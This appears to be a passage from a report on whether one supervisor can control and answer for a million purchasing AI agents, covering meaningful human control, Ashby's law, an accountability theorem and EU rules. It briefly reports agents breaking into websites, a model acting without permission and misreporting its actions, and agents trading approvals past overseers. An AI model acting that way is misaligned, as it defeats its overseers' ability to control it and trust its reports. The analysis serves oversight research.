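An agent whose estimates are right on average but scattered scores 1, while an agent that always underestimates delivery times by two days scores 0, or perfect coherence, even though its estimates are always wrong. The programme therefore also has to measure whether missions succeed.

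The published metrics set no targets for the number of questions that reach the person, the person's workload, or the time between an order to stop and confirmation that every agent has stopped. The call describes its metrics as provisional and asks the evaluators to add to them, so these measures may still be added. Without them, a collective could meet every target even if its supervisor did not know what the agents were doing.

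Britain's ARIA plans to test agents with real money and outside opponents in *Scaling Trust*, a programme worth nearly £50 million. The programme will build an arena in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. This should reveal faults that a company's own staff would not think to plant. The arena will test secure dealing between rival organisations, so it may not show how much one supervisor can handle. ARIA expects to open it in early 2027, about when DICE is due to begin.

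## Whether one person can answer for the whole system

If the purchasing company's agents do serious damage, the company will name its supervisor as the person in charge. An assessor such as an auditor, regulator or court then has to decide whether that person controlled the system or was responsible only on paper.

### Two conditions of control

A useful test comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but lawmakers and engineers had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions, both of them necessary:

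- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
- *Tracing.* At least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person understands that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

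A person can be "in the loop" without meeting these conditions. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, has nothing to base a decision on. Control also does not require a person to be present at each act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, in principle, a person could control a weapon that selects its target long after the order, so a supervisor who never sees a particular deal might still control it.

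Good results do not prove tracking. In one of their examples, a program seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photos, but it was only detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The company's 25% rule has the same weakness, since it would allow four suppliers that share one factory.

Tracing allows for a gap in time between a person's decision and the outcome they answer for. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a supervisor can answer for a deal that closed while they were asleep if they understood, when they set the agents' limits, what the agents might do within them.

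The condition is not met when one person understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limitations but assume that the commander will answer for its use, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon but is still guilty.

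### What an assessor can check

To test tracking, the assessor can ask the supervisor why the company buys the way it does, before either of them looks at the settings. The assessor then changes the relevant facts one at a time in a shadow run and checks whether the deals change.

| The supervisor's reason | What the assessor changes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than we can afford | Lowers the daily cap to $900,000 | The owner of the cap refuses purchases above it, so the system tracks the reason |
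| Survive the loss of a supplier | Reveals that four suppliers share a factory | Nothing changes unless a rule counts them as one supplier |
| Treat small suppliers fairly | Makes the agents underpay them by a cent | Nothing changes if overseers rank problems by their size in dollars |

To test tracing, the assessor can ask the supervisor how much the agents could spend overnight, how long a full stop takes, which deals go through when nobody answers, and who might have grounds to complain. The answers should match the results of the company's trials. If agents' permissions last five minutes but the supervisor believes withdrawing them stops every agent at once, the supervisor does not understand the system. The assessor should also ask the engineers who built the gate what they know that the supervisor doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators have a duty to check whether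 a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make this check feasible.

Accountability also depends on the records. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assign accountability to named roles in advance, and to give every copy of an agent its own lasting identity. If a million agents run on one model and the log identifies only the model, nobody can trace a bad deal to the agent that made it. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if the person "can independently see into the loop". An assessor can check this by asking the supervisor to open the original record behind a summary.

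In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) warn of "oversight theatre", in which documented rules and regular inspections satisfy a checklist without affecting what the system does. One way to detect it is to check whether the last ten inspections led to any rule changes. If they didn't, either the rules needed no changes or nobody was really inspecting.

### The argument from Ashby's law

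A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to rule out control by one person. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published it in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Suppose that *D* different disturbances can hit a system, that its controller has *R* different responses, and that under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The system then has at least *D*/*R* possible outcomes. With six disturbances and two responses, at least three outcomes remain possible, whatever the controller does. Holding the system to a single outcome takes at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

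Applied to the company, the argument runs as follows:

1. To keep a system within its limits, its controller needs a different response for every disturbance that calls for one.
2. A million negotiating agents can go wrong in more ways than one person has responses.
3. The supervisor is the controller.
4. Therefore the system will not stay within its limits, and the supervisor is not really in control.

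The numbers seem to support the second premise. Suppose 20 of the day's 20 million deals are bad. There are about 2⁴²⁴ possible sets of 20 deals, so identifying the right one takes at least 424 yes-or-no answers, even with the best possible questions. The supervisor makes only 240 decisions a day. If each decision had four options, it could provide as much information as two yes-or-no answers, for a total of 480. That would be enough only if each deal were simply good or bad and the questions were perfect.

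The best reply rejects the third premise, because the controller includes the gate, the owners of the limits and the machine overseers as well as the supervisor. A rule that the supervisor approves once can produce 20 million answers a day, and Ashby wrote about amplifying a regulator's capacity in this way. The first premise counts only disturbances that need different responses, and a single response, refusal, handles every kind of action that isn't on the permitted list.

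Baum and colleagues describe what such control in advance involves. The person responsible writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh where the rules give no answer, and when it must ask. Afterwards the person inspects what happened and revises the document. Their account covers one person with one or more agents but leaves out systems in which agents negotiate jointly, so it supports the company's case only by analogy.

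For spending caps and other limits that software can compute, the reply succeeds, because the gate can respond to every deal. But the supervisor also has to understand the rules, including how they interact. At two minutes per rule, one person could review 1,000 rules in about four working days. Checking every pair of those rules for clashes, also at two minutes each, would take more than eight years. With 100 rules, checking the pairs would take about 21 working days, which is feasible. An assessor should therefore count the rules, since a supervisor may have approved each one without knowing what they do together.

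Rules for single acts can also miss harm that comes only from a pattern of acts. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent manages the calendar of a research group's leader. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. The leader would never have wanted this, and only someone who looks at the whole week's decisions will notice it.

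The reply is hardest to apply to overseers built on language models. They can respond to cases that no rule covers, but their responses depend on what the model learned, which may not be what the supervisor wants. Those responses count as the supervisor's control only if changing the supervisor's reasons changes the verdicts, which the assessor can also test in a shadow run.

### The Accountability Horizon

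Even if the supervisor can keep the system within its limits, there may be outcomes for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem to this effect. They consider people and AI agents that affect one another, and set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- *Attributability.* Only parties whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
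- *Foreseeability.* No party's share exceeds the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
- *Non-vacuity.* At least one party bears more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to 100%.

They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human would approve, and the other is the share of its beliefs that the human could not infer. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any agent in a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then foresee its joint result with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Since the shares must total 1, all four requirements can hold only if

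Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold for the autonomy score is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. In a hospital example, a physician, a diagnostic program and a program that recommends treatments form a loop of three with a score of 0.175, far below the threshold. A group of trading agents scores 0.621, just under 0.67. If its score rose to 0.70, 10% of the responsibility would belong to nobody.

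In this theory, systems without such feedback loops stay governable however autonomous their agents are. When an AI system drafts a policy and officials review it without sending anything back in the same round, each party's contribution can be considered separately. In a loop, each party keeps adjusting to the others, so the outcome is no longer the sum of their separate effects. More audits would not help, because an audit cannot change what people were able to foresee at the time. Making an agent's reasoning visible helps because it lowers the agent's autonomy score.

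An agent and the supervisor form a loop of two whenever the agent refers a deal, reads the answer and adjusts its offer. If 80% of the agent's actions fell outside what the supervisor would approve and the supervisor could not infer 70% of its beliefs, the score would be 0.56 and 12% of the responsibility would belong to no one. The company could break the loop by making each answer final, which is a sensible precaution whether or not the theorem is right, because it stops an agent from rewording a request until the supervisor agrees.

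The theorem's assumptions fit the company poorly. It assumes that feedback settles into one stable result, which excludes the price swings and overcorrections that a supervisor has most reason to fear. It also assumes that the connections between parties are fixed, while purchasing agents find new partners all the time. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and showed that their formulas agree with one another, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured these quantities in working systems.

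Unpredictable agents also do not necessarily produce an unpredictable outcome. If a delivery is late nine days in ten no matter what anyone does, we can predict a late delivery with 90% confidence without knowing what any agent is thinking. A large population can even be easier to predict than a single agent. For example, if the company's agents err independently, their total spending is more predictable than the spending of any one of them.

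The foreseeability requirement would cause trouble even in cases that don't involve AI. Under it, a speeding driver who runs a 1% risk of hitting someone, and does hit someone, could bear only 1% of the responsibility. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that in law only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not its exact course, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. The paper cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

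The deeper disagreement is over whether responsibility has to be divided into shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that courts can hold several defendants liable together for a harm that nobody can divide, and that the impossibility no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Baum and colleagues say responsibility does not have to be split, so the person who deploys an agent and the company that built it can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The person is answerable even without being at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Being answerable means owing an explanation, and blame follows only if the person can neither justify nor excuse what happened. On this view, the purchasing supervisor can answer for a deal that nobody could have foreseen.

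### The dispute over swarms

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would avoid these difficulties by outlawing large swarms of agents. Davenport argues that one person can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and that beyond that number even a group of people could not follow everything the agents do. Davenport's examples include the attack on Hugging Face and break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Australian government websites. Davenport also does not trust agents to monitor one another, and the false alarms and traded approvals described in earlier sections give some reason for that distrust.

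In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes the opposite experience. He had expected that people would have to design organisations for agents much as they build companies, and that this would take years. He now thinks he was wrong, because agents have learned to organise their own work. He doesn't conclude that they are safe, and mentions that OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had acted without permission and misreported its actions in testing. He also doesn't know how well self-organising agents handle long, routine work, which includes most purchasing.

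Mollick and Davenport are mostly answering different questions. Agents that divide their work well may still pursue something their owner never wanted, so Mollick's observation doesn't refute Davenport's argument. But Davenport assumes that control means following every act, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject. DARPA's DICE programme is based on the idea that local rules can keep a large collective of agents within its user's intent, though it has yet to run its first trials.

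If the number of agents one person may run is limited, an inspector can check compliance by counting agents, which is easier than judging intentions, and each person has fewer agents to coordinate. But what the agents are allowed to do seems to matter more than how many there are. A single agent broke into the gym's booking system, and 10,000 agents solved a mathematical problem without being able to spend money. People could also easily meet the limit without reducing the total number of agents. If 111,111 people each ran nine agents that traded in one market, there would still be about a million agents, and nobody would be responsible for their combined effect.

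In an open population, there is already no one person who can answer for the whole system. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He suggests asking whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach a person with the authority to put it right. A purchasing company's supervisor could reverse a deal for a wronged supplier. But if prices rose because the agents of fifty companies reacted to one another, none of their supervisors could reverse the increase.

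### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. As Baum and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues describe it, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
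- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article sets no maximum number of agents per person. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

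Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that the Act does not define "agent" and that the rules for an agent depend on the field it works in, what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices generally is not, unless it also judges people's creditworthiness. The company's agents, which buy labels and bolts, would probably not be covered.

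For systems the rule does cover, it is unclear what it means for agents. Baum and colleagues read the duty to detect "unexpected performance" as applying to patterns across many actions. On that reading, a person could comply by setting rules in advance and inspecting the results. No court has tested this, because the article does not yet apply. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

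### Legal limits built into agents

Existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. To address this, Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry ties every agent to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent also has a legal instrument that software evaluates when the agent acts, and a clause in it can apply the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.

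In the purchasing company, the gate could do this work. If a government banned trade with a supplier at noon, an order placed at 12:01 would fail without anyone at the company having to update a list. Withdrawing the instrument would end the agent's legal authority, a step that Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch. Suppliers would also gain, because they could look up who answers for the agent bargaining with them.

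The plan works best for laws whose requirements software can check. Many laws depend on words such as "reasonable", and using a model to interpret them would bring back the errors that led the company to prefer fixed rules. Blycha and colleagues list faulty drafting and parties outside the scheme among the plan's limits, and they have not yet tested it in practice.

AULA would also leave the assessor to check whether any human understands what an agent is doing. A company is a legal person, so an agent could have a valid entry in the registry even if no human understood it.
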